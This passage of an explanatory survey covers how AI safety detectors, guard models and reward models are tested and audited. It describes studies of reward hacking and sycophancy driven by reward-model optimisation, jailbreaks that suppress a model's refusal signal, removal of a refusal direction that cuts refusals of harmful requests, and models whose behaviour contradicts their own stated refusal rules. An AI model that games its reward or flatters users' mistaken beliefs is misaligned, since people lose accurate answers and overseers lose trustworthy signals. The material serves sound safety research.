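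A document can appear to determine verdicts that come mostly from its reader's habits. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment over 300 lines long. Each rule is there to resolve some borderline case that would otherwise remain unresolved. If a guard model really applies such a document, deleting a rule should change its verdict on the cases that depend on that rule.

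Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran this test on three models. They took content that broke a supplied policy and deleted only the rule or rules it broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model, correctly changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a larger model trained specifically to apply supplied policies, did so in only 36%.

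Li and colleagues also deleted the whole policy, and all three models then labeled nearly everything safe. DynaGuard therefore needs some policy before it will flag content, so what it learned to classify as harmful can't alone explain its results. The presence of rules may trigger a general check for harm that depends little on which rules they are.

The remaining rules could also have justified some of the flags. Suppose a company forbids insults to customers in one rule and unprofessional language in another, and the dataset lists only the first as broken by "You're an idiot". If the first rule is removed, a guard model that flags the message under the second is applying the policy correctly, but the test counts this as a failure. The result is therefore reliable only if the dataset lists every rule each example breaks, and confirming that would require somebody to check the content against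 all the remaining rules.

Overlapping rules probably don't explain the whole difference, because all three models were given the same test. The fairest comparison is between DynaGuard and Qwen with reasoning, because their F1 scores under the full policy were close (56.6% and 55.1%). Qwen without reasoning scored 26.9%, and a model that misses many violations can score well after a rule is removed just because it tends to call things safe.

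Li and colleagues also reordered the rules, which should make no difference unless the policy gives some rules priority. Accuracy is measured on a collection of policy-based examples, and "same verdict" is the share of examples on which the model's verdict did not change with the order.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
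| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard was the most accurate in the original order, but lost 7.4 points when the order changed. GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning, gained 6.4 points, but that gain is no better evidence that it was applying the rules than DynaGuard's loss. DynaGuard's verdicts were the second most consistent of the four, but when they changed, they mostly changed for the worse, which suggests that it had learned to rely on something about the usual order.

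Li and colleagues conclude that training DynaGuard on policies eroded an ability that general models keep. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because they used Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. Testing DynaGuard against the model it started from would show whether the training was responsible. Li and colleagues also had a reason to look for weaknesses in existing systems, because they were proposing a rival. Their guard model has to name the rule that the content breaks, and it trains on policy lists that never repeat. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on their main tests. These concerns don't make the probes wrong, and the probes are simple enough for anyone to repeat, including DynaGuard's developers.

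### The same image under different policies

Another way to test whether a detector follows the policy or its habits is to keep the content fixed and change the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 265 images, each paired with seven or eight policies on average. For instance, a policy for medical education may allow nudity in a medical context, while a policy for a family service blocks all nudity. All but three of the images were acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others, so a model that judged only the image would have to get many of these cases wrong.

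Three models described each image, recording facts such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. A short program then applied each policy to the description most of them agreed on. The correct verdict for an image could therefore change only if the policy changed.

Song and colleagues scored the models on accuracy, F1 and a policy shift score, which rewards a model only if it correctly handles changes of verdict on the same image. The table shows results for 12 policies they excluded from their own model's training.

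| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 69.9 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 61.1 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 54.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 50.7 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| People | 90.0 | 91.1 | – |

F1 can be misleading here. If half of the cases should be blocked, a guard model that ignores the policy and blocks everything has an F1 of 67. On policies similar to those PolicyShiftGuard was trained on, one general-purpose model had an F1 of 65.9, an accuracy of 50.0 and a policy shift score of 2.0, which is roughly what blocking everything would produce.

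PolicyShiftGuard owes much of its success to its training on matched pairs. In each pair, the image is the same, but one policy blocks it and the other allows it. Let *s*₁ be the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy and *s*₀ its score under the permissive one. The model pays a penalty of

max(0, *m* − (*s*₁ − *s*₀))

where *m* is the gap that the developers want between the two scores. If *m* is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the penalty is 0.6. A model that ignores the policy gives both the same score and pays the full penalty of 1 every time. Ordinary labels also discourage this, but less directly, because they penalise each verdict separately.

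This training closely resembles what the policy shift score measures, so accuracy is a fairer way to compare PolicyShiftGuard-7B with other models. Gemini was more accurate than PolicyShiftGuard on the unseen policies, and both were far behind people. PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy fell from 86.3% on familiar kinds of policy to 69.9% on unseen ones. People scored 88% on the familiar policies and 90% on the unseen ones, and Gemini's accuracy rose by eight points, so the unseen policies were not harder in themselves. PolicyShiftGuard had learned to respond to changes in the rules, but part of that skill was specific to the policies it had trained on.

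### Legal reasons for unfair terms

Lawyers and computer scientists were giving detectors written reasons before today's guard models existed. CLAUDETTE, a research project based in Italy, trained classifiers to find potentially unfair terms in online consumer contracts. European law provides a theory of unfairness for such contracts. A term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between them at the consumer's expense. This test is too general to apply by matching words, so lawyers connect it to particular terms through narrower reasons, for example that a term lets the company close an account at any time without notice.

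*Detecting and Explaining Unfairness in Consumer Contracts Through Memory Networks* (Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier with such reasons stored in its memory. The network compares a contract term with each stored reason, weights the reasons by their apparent relevance, and uses the weighted combination to classify the term. The researchers also trained some versions to select the reasons that lawyers had linked to the term. Access to the reasons improved accuracy, and those the network selected could serve as explanations.

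This supports the idea that reasons carry information that verdicts don't. But a network that has learned to use a fixed set of reasons may not respond sensibly when someone rewrites one. If a court decided that closing an account without notice was fair, deleting the corresponding reason might not change the network's verdict, just as deleting a rule often didn't change DynaGuard's. The section "Finding out what a detector represents" discusses whether the reason a network selects is also what produced its verdict.

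### What it takes to update a detector

Suppose a platform decides that mocking public figures no longer counts as harassment. If its detector was trained on ordinary labels, somebody has to find and relabel the old examples that the change affects, then retrain the network. If the old posts are labelled only "harassment", annotators have to reread them to find the ones that mock public figures. The retrained network may also classify other posts differently, as Guarini's network might have done.

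To change the rules for a constitutional classifier, developers edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. Sharma and colleagues present the ease of this process as a main advantage of their method. It avoids most of the rereading, but developers still have to track which examples came from which version of the rules. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues at IBM offer a standard format for this in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (2026). Each policy file has a version number and lists what a chatbot's reply may and may not contain. Software can use the same file to generate training data and to check replies while the chatbot is in use.

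When the operator of a policy-reading guard model edits the policy, the new rule applies at once, but checking that the verdicts follow it is harder. SingGuard still flagged behaviours on its built-in list 28% of the time when no supplied rule forbade them. At that rate, a platform that decided to allow posts mocking public figures would still remove about 280 of every 1,000. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends running a revised policy on sample content before introducing it. As in the tests described above, the samples could include pairs of posts that fall on either side of the new rule's boundary, posts judged under both the old and new rules, and posts that the change should not affect.

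OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of the total computing power in some recent launches to safety reasoning. To save money, it uses small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm to select content for Safety Reasoner to examine. These classifiers learned from labels and do not read the policy. If an operator with a similar arrangement widened its policy to cover content that the first classifier didn't select, the edit would have no effect on that content until somebody retrained the classifier, because the model that reads the policy would never receive it.

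### Understanding the words of a policy

Even a very detailed policy consists of words that a detector has to interpret. The OpenAI guide includes a sample policy that defines spam as "unsolicited, repetitive, deceptive, or low-value promotional content". It allows "Thanks for subscribing—here's your welcome guide" but not "Check out my Shopify course" followed by a web address. To connect these examples to the word "unsolicited", a reader has to know that subscribers have agreed to receive such messages. The policy could define "unsolicited" too, but the definition would use other words, and at some point the reader has to understand the words without further help.

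The guide's advice about writing policies assumes this. It recommends including definitions, criteria, and examples of content that does and doesn't violate the policy, and it warns against words like "generally" and "usually". It also suggests keeping each policy to around 400 to 600 tokens, because a longer one may confuse the model. A 300-line definition of harassment settles more cases in principle, but it is also harder for the model to follow.

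Song and colleagues went further than most in making rules mechanical. Their program could apply a policy on nudity without understanding anything, but only after three models had processed the image and recorded whether the setting was medical. The rule "allow nudity in medical contexts" takes one line of code, but a network has to learn to recognise a medical context through training, and it relies on whatever proxy cues it has picked up, which might include white coats.

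A model's habits can also distort how it interprets a word that the policy defines clearly. This may be why supplying a definition of hate speech did not close the gap for women described in "What the labels measure". Adding another sentence to the definition may help, but it may not if the model misinterprets the sentences already there.

Some developers deliberately rely on the model's own understanding of harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chatbot Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after it responds. Claude receives only a short instruction, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones. Mistakes that both systems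 make would not show up in this comparison. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed and that a policy written in advance might not have covered. However, an operator who disagrees with an assessment has hardly any text to edit.

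## Finding out what a detector represents

A guard model can receive a clear policy and return the right verdict through a process that has little to do with the policy. A causal model recovered from the guard model's behaviour would not show that process, so an auditor has to examine the network's internal activity or read the explanations it outputs.

### Three tests of representation

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hate speech detector represents whether a post targets a protected group. The auditor labels 1,000 posts, half of which target such a group, and records the numbers inside the detector as it processes each one. The auditor then trains a probe to predict the label from those numbers. If the probe is right about 95% of new posts, the information can be read from the detector's internal activity, which is the weakest test of whether the detector represents it. Guarini's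 analysis of hidden units produced evidence of this kind.

The detector may still not use the information. For example, the probe might rely on one internal number, *t*, which is usually 1 if a post targets a protected group and 0 if it doesn't. Another number, *w*, measures how violent the wording is, and the detector flags every post with *w* above 2, whatever the value of *t*. If the auditor sets *t* to 0 for every post, the probe can no longer tell the two kinds of post apart and its accuracy falls to 50%, but the detector's verdicts don't change. The detector may have inherited *t* from a language model that tracked whom each sentence was about, and never learned to use it for this task.

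A stronger test is to change the information and see whether the verdict changes. If the detector instead flagged posts with *t* + *w* above 3.5, it would flag the same post, whose total is 4. Changing *t* from 1 to 0 would lower the total to 3 and reverse the verdict, so *t* would be one of the causes of the verdict.

Even then, *t* might work only on posts like the ones the auditor tried. If those posts were all about five ethnic groups, *t* could be a set of cues for those five. The strongest of the three tests is whether *t* also works on new kinds of posts, such as posts about a religion or posts that insult a group without naming it. The auditor has to check that the old probe still works on these posts and that changing *t* still changes the verdicts.

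Real networks usually spread information like this over many numbers, so researchers look for a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of them. If *h* is the list of internal numbers and *d* is a direction of length 1, they can remove the information along *d* by replacing *h* with

h − (h · d)d

where *h · d* measures how far *h* extends in that direction.

Removing the information can mislead in two ways. The network may hold a second copy elsewhere, in which case unchanged verdicts prove little. Training a new probe after the removal would reveal the copy. The removal may also change verdicts by damaging unrelated abilities. Removing a random direction shows how much damage to expect.

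The first problem may explain why disabling 45 informative neurons barely affected the choices of Goel and colleagues' driverless-car network. Either the other 211 neurons in that part of the network held the same information, or the network made its choices without using that information. A new probe trained on those 211 neurons would help decide between these explanations.

### What the probe has learned by itself

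A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it can learn a rule that the network has not. If most posts that target protected groups name a group, the probe can score well just by detecting names. One control is to train an equally simple classifier on the words alone. Another is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If either does as well as the original probe, the original score is poor evidence that the network has learned the concept. A more direct control is to change the meaning of the examples while keeping their form, or the reverse.

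Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, applied several controls to probes that detect harmful requests from a language model's internal activity. They trained 14 probes across seven models, each on the same collection of harmless requests and one of two collections of harmful ones. Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate on new requests from the collections used to train it. On two collections of harmful requests it had not been trained on, no probe detected more than 43.4%, and one detected none of the requests in HarmBench.

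A threshold set too high could explain part of this collapse, since harmful requests might score higher than harmless ones and still fall below it. But the probe that flagged none of HarmBench's harmful requests wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless requests in an unfamiliar collection. It was therefore more likely to flag these harmless requests than the harmful ones, and lowering the threshold would not remove the false positives.

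The team also had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A second rewrite changed the phrasing but kept the harmless meaning. The table shows the probes' accuracy on requests from a collection called AdvBench.

| Language model | Original requests | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, rephrased |
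|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes wrongly flagged about three-quarters or more of the harmless requests that kept the original structure, but far fewer when the phrasing changed. They also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). These results are strong evidence that the probes relied on form and vocabulary.

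Wang, Wei and colleagues also found that a classifier using counts of words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar collections. This control is less conclusive because it shows that wording was enough to separate the collections, but not that the probes relied on it.

None of this shows that the language models lack a representation of harm. A probe learns whatever feature most easily separates its training examples, which here may have been the style of the requests. If so, a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests with matching structure might find a feature in the same network that tracks harm more closely.

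### Recognising harm and refusing to help

Chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal is in effect a judgment that the request is harmful. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in a model's activations that largely controls refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeats the experiment. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% and left refusals of harmless ones at zero. The direction clearly affects whether the model refuses, but it might represent either the harmfulness of the request or just the decision to refuse.

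Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in a chatbot's internal activity. They compared this activity at two points: at the last word or piece of a word in the user's instruction, and at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. The useful cases were the chatbot's mistakes, when it accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests the chatbot had accepted looked more like other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they looked more like the harmless requests it had accepted. Harmless requests it had refused showed the reverse pattern.

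The team then calculated a harmfulness direction at the first point by subtracting the average activity on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They took a refusal direction from the second point. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But adding either one to the activity on a harmless request made the chatbot refuse, so the team could not tell from refusals alone what each direction represented.

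To separate the harmfulness and refusal directions, the team changed the question. They told the chatbot what a user wanted to make, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". When the user wanted to make a cake, it normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not. When the user wanted to make a bomb, it normally answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

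The bomb case suggests that the refusal direction pushes the chatbot towards negative words, even when "No" means that a bomb is harmless. A reader of the team's online summary objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, and Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction might produce refusal words without representing the idea of refusing. The evidence is better for the harmfulness direction, which changed the answer in the way that a judgement of harm should.

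There is also some evidence that the harmfulness signal works on new kinds of cases. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, so Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies requests by the harmfulness signal alone. On harmful requests disguised with persuasion techniques, it was 75% accurate in the language model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Meta's Llama Guard 3. The signal also changed little when the team retrained the chatbot to accept harmful requests.

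However, the harmfulness direction varied from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction was more uniform. This suggests that the chatbots have something closer to a list of related harms than to the single common element that philosophers want from a theory. The harmfulness direction may also partly track dangerous subjects, since adding "bomb-like topic" to a request for a cake could make the answer "Certainly" too. Testing Latent Guard on the bread-for-bomb requests would be a good test of this.

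*HARC* (2026) builds on this distinction by extracting both directions from two other language models and following them into the models' answers. For an auditor, this means a wrong verdict may come from a failure to recognise harm or a failure to act on it. These faults call for different repairs, and Redwood's injury classifier seemed to have both.

### Reasons that match the verdict

Most auditors cannot inspect a commercial detector's internal activity, but many guard models now write out reasons for their verdicts. The models in the identity-swap study gave different reasons for the same words about different groups, so auditors can at least use stated reasons to find inconsistencies. It is harder to establish whether those reasons show what caused a verdict.

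Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, measure two things about a written rationale: whether it correctly applies the policy, and whether the verdict follows from it. Another language model scores the rationale on each. The overall score is

S = λ × (policy score) + (1 − λ) × (verdict score)

where λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose λ is a half and both scores are out of 10. A rationale that correctly identifies a threat might get 9 for policy, but if the guard model then outputs "safe", the verdict score might be 2 and the total 5.5. The team calls this under-enforcement. Over-enforcement is the opposite error, in which the rationale finds nothing wrong but the verdict is "unsafe". Both occurred in a guard model with ordinary training on rationales.

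The measure is useful as a warning, because verdicts were less accurate in groups of examples with lower scores. But a higher score doesn't guarantee a better detector. A 7-billion-parameter guard model trained with DPO, a standard method, was more consistent than ConsisGuard's own version of the model (9.65 against 9.36) but had a lower average F1 on harmful requests (80.7 against 81.6). A detector's consistency can rise when the reasons it writes fit its wrong verdicts as well as its right ones.

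The training data encourages this. The model that wrote the example rationales received the correct verdict along with the content, so each rationale justified an answer known in advance. Wang, Chu and colleagues removed low-scoring examples and added a second stage of training that targets the internal components that most affect the rationale and the verdict. That stage raised average F1 on requests only from 81.1 to 81.6, though it did more than training randomly chosen components in the same way.

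The score depends only on the rationale's text, so it doesn't show whether the rationale caused the verdict. A guard model could react to a slur and still get full marks for writing a faultless paragraph about protected groups. To test whether the rationale affects the verdict, an auditor could edit it before the model gives its verdict, for example by replacing "this is a threat" with "this is a quotation from a film". If the verdict never changed, the rationale would have no effect on it. The auditor could also test the contract classifier described in the last section, which uses a weighted combination of lawyers' reasons, by deleting the reason with the largest weight and running the classifier again to see whether the verdict changes.

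### Rules that models state for themselves

Another approach is to ask a model for its general rules and then check whether its behaviour matches them. Mittal (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* with four language models and 45 categories of harm. Each model answered five questions about its policy on each category, including when it would make exceptions. A judge model classified the answers as absolute refusal, refusal with stated conditions, or a rule that also depends on how the user frames the request. Mittal then gave the models test requests in fresh conversations, collected 47,496 observations, and calculated how often the models followed their stated rules.

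| Model | Behaviour matched stated rule | Categories with no clear rule |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80.0% | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.4% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 0 |

The models gave the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories. In most mismatches between a model's stated rule and its behaviour, the rule was to always refuse but the model complied. DeepSeek's stated rule, for example, was to refuse all requests for religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. It complied with all ten of the original requests in that category.

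The low scores mostly reflect whether models still refuse a request after it is reworded, because the main source of harmful requests had 450 originals and 9,000 reworded versions. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals but only 23% of the reworded ones. The questionnaire also required precise rules and included a warning that a test would follow, which Mittal acknowledges may have pushed the models towards absolute answers. Mittal counted it as a refusal when the hosting company's separate filter blocked a request to o4-mini, so some of that model's consistency may be due to the filter.

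Even so, the audit is good evidence against many of the stated rules. If DeepSeek complies every time, "always refuse" can't be the rule that governs its behaviour. When a model's behaviour matches a stated rule, the audit gives much weaker evidence for that rule and can't confirm that it explains the behaviour. For example, a model that refuses anything containing the word "weapon" would match the rule "I refuse all requests for help with weapons" on a test full of that word.

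### Explanations on request

A guard model takes longer to reach a verdict if it writes out its reasons first. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reasons without words by feeding its internal states back into itself a few times before it gives a verdict. The largest version takes 57 milliseconds, while GuardReasoner, a comparable model that writes a rationale first, takes 792. A separate network, the audit decoder, can write an explanation on request, using the original text and the guard model's internal states.

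A language model judged 87.7% of these explanations acceptable for the largest version. People who checked 386 explanations by the same criteria agreed with the judge about 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues also tested decoders that received only part of the information.

| What the decoder received | Acceptable, 3B guard model | Acceptable, 8B guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Text and internal states | 86.5% | 87.7% |
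| Internal states only | 38.1% | 59.0% |
| Text only | 83.8% | 83.8% |

The last row is the most useful to an auditor because it shows that a decoder with no access to the guard model's internal states still wrote acceptable explanations 83.8% of the time. A decoder can therefore produce most of the acceptable explanations by reading the post and giving a sensible reason. Access to the internal states added three or four percentage points. The decoder also learned from shortened versions of existing rationales, which did not record how this guard model reached its verdicts.

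A user asked whether "digoxen" was fatal, and a chatbot answered that it was not. Digoxin is a heart drug, and an overdose can kill. The guard model wrongly labelled the answer harmless, and the decoder's explanation was that the answer gave factual information without negative implications. Liu and colleagues accept that an explanation can be useful without being causally faithful. A stronger test would be to give the decoder the text of one post and the guard model's internal states from another. If the explanation didn't change, it would not depend on the guard model's reasoning.

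### What an auditor can conclude today

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain completely how neural networks produce their behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

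Lindsey argues that as models improve, they do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss more problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Lindsey thinks it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity. That urgency is not evidence that the existing methods are reliable. Lindsey's team also investigates incidents in which models behaved badly, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

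Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. When Claude was completing a couplet, the tool's output indicated that Claude had planned to end on "rabbit" before it reached the end of the line. An auditor should treat such text as a hypothesis, as with the output of REALGUARD's decoder. If the text indicates that a detector represented a protected group, the auditor still has to alter that part of the activity and see whether the verdict changes.

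An auditor with full access to a detector can already establish limited claims about what it represents. For example, the auditor might find that removing the information about protected targets reverses 300 of 500 "hateful" verdicts, that removing random directions reverses five, and that the result holds for two groups absent from the probe's training data. This would be good evidence that the detector represents one part of a theory of hate speech and uses it. The other 200 verdicts would remain unexplained, and no current method can show that the auditor has found everything that influences the 300. An auditor who sees only verdicts and written reasons can catch contradictions and false self-descriptions, but has no comparable way to show that a reason that fits a verdict also produced it.

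## Reward models and the pressure of optimisation

An audit examines a detector on texts already collected. A reward model's scores, however, affect which texts it scores next, because developers use those scores to train the model that produces the texts.

### Scores from comparisons

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, and an annotator marks the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains in its account of reward models that people often find comparisons easier than ratings and make them more reliably. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns two scores into a prediction:

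P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices more probable, using the same −log *p* penalty as Redwood's classifier.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Scores of 5 and 3 predict an 88% chance that the annotator prefers the first answer. Scores of 105 and 103 predict the same, so the comparisons can't determine which pair is right. The scale therefore has no natural point above which an answer is acceptable. If both answers help a burglar, the annotator still picks one, and the label doesn't record that both are harmful. A developer who wanted to use the reward model as a guard model would need other evidence to set a threshold. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only between answers that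 the training comparisons connect, directly or through other answers.

A more serious ambiguity arises when two features occur together. Suppose that in every training pair, one answer is correct and also 50 words longer than the other, and annotators choose it 88% of the time. The reward model could give 2 points for correctness and nothing for length. It could give 0.04 points per extra word and nothing for correctness. Or it could give 1 point for correctness and 0.02 per extra word. All three rules score the correct answer 2 points higher, so they fit the comparisons equally well, and more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them.

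Preference labels can also reflect annotators' habits as well as the quality of the answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models each choice as a mixture of the real difference in quality, the attention the annotator pays to it, and a default leaning towards one answer. If annotators choose an answer 88% of the time, it could be 2 points better, or it could be 1 point worse but favoured by 3 points out of habit, perhaps because it looks thorough. The paper proves that neither a larger reward model nor more labels of this kind can distinguish these explanations without further assumptions.

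### Training another model on the score

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Suppose the reward model has learned to give 1 point for a correct answer and 0.02 per extra word. A wrong answer with 60 extra words scores 1.2, which beats the 1 point for a correct answer with none. This rule made no errors on the training pairs, where the longer answer was always the correct one, and it would rank every similar test pair correctly. But a chatbot can learn to add words much more easily than it can learn medicine. If it gets half of its medical questions right, improving to 60% raises its average score by 0.1, the same gain it would get from adding five words to every answer.

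The highest scores still go to answers that are both correct and very long, so training with this rule need not make the chatbot less accurate, but it encourages padding wherever padding is the easier way to gain points. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias instead of the quality. A bias that rarely changes the ranking of ordinary answers can therefore dominate the score once a model has learned to increase it.

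*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in early experiments at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the annotators. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. The team then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models' scores and scored its answers with the large one. The large model's score, called the gold reward, rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

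For best-of-N selection, the gold reward closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where *d* measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from its original ones (it is the square root of a standard quantity called the KL divergence). The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and has vanished completely at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

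Larger reward models and more comparisons generally led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. These experiments probably understate the difficulty of learning from real annotators, because the large model's labels were perfectly consistent.

### Length, style and agreement

Later studies identified specific biases in reward models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then compared which of the two versions reward models chose with which version the majority of three people chose.

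The models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness. A strong preference for a feature is not necessarily an error. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, so the models and people disagreed in only about 15% of those comparisons.

Some of the biases may come from small imbalances in the training data. When only one of two training answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, people mildly disliked the five exaggerated features, which had an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices. The same features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

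The RM-Bench benchmark tests whether a reward model can recognise the better answer even when the worse one has the more polished style, as it does at the benchmark's hard level. The table shows accuracy figures collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B (v0.2) | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
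| Nemotron 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The first model did worse than guessing at the hard level, so style outweighed substance in most cases, much as 60 extra words outweighed a correct answer. The newer V2 models are considerably better, even at a small fraction of the size, but the largest one in the table still scores more than 20 points lower at the hard level than at the easy level.

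Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied reward models' preference for answers that agree with the user. They took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

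They also tested optimisation using best-of-N selection. Increasing N made the chatbot agree with the mistake more often on these questions and less often on the others.

Selection amplifies any trait that is more common among top-scoring answers than among answers in general. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers endorse a mistake, but half of the top-scoring tenth do, and endorsement is otherwise unrelated to the score. A batch of 16 answers includes at least one from the top tenth 81% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from each batch therefore raises the rate of endorsement from 20% to about 44%.

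Shapira and colleagues trace this bias to annotators, who may prefer supportive answers or share the user's mistake. If so, fitting their labels more closely would preserve the bias. They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief, and prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing such agreement while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. But the penalty requires a second detector to identify agreement with false beliefs, and they warn that optimisation could exploit that detector's errors too.

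### Values from the underlying language model

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so its scores may also reflect what it learned before training on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, language models from Meta and Google. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

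In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern across 54 prompts, with Llama-based models ranking words about individual achievement higher and Gemma-based models favouring words about relationships. The language models these reward models were built from showed the same difference.

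The team then trained its own reward models on identical data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Roughly 100,000 comparisons or more were needed to largely remove it, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and Qwen, a Chinese language model.

The result shows that the labels do not fully determine the values reflected in the scores. As with the jade example, the learner needs some way of extending its examples to new cases. Here that comes partly from the underlying language model, so an auditor would not find that part even by checking every label. One-word answers are a narrow test, however, and a preference for "Freedom" might have little effect on how a model scores a paragraph about medication.

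### What benchmark accuracy predicts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best model averaged 84.1% across six areas. It scored 96.7% on safety, which tests whether a model prefers refusal or compliance when each is appropriate, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

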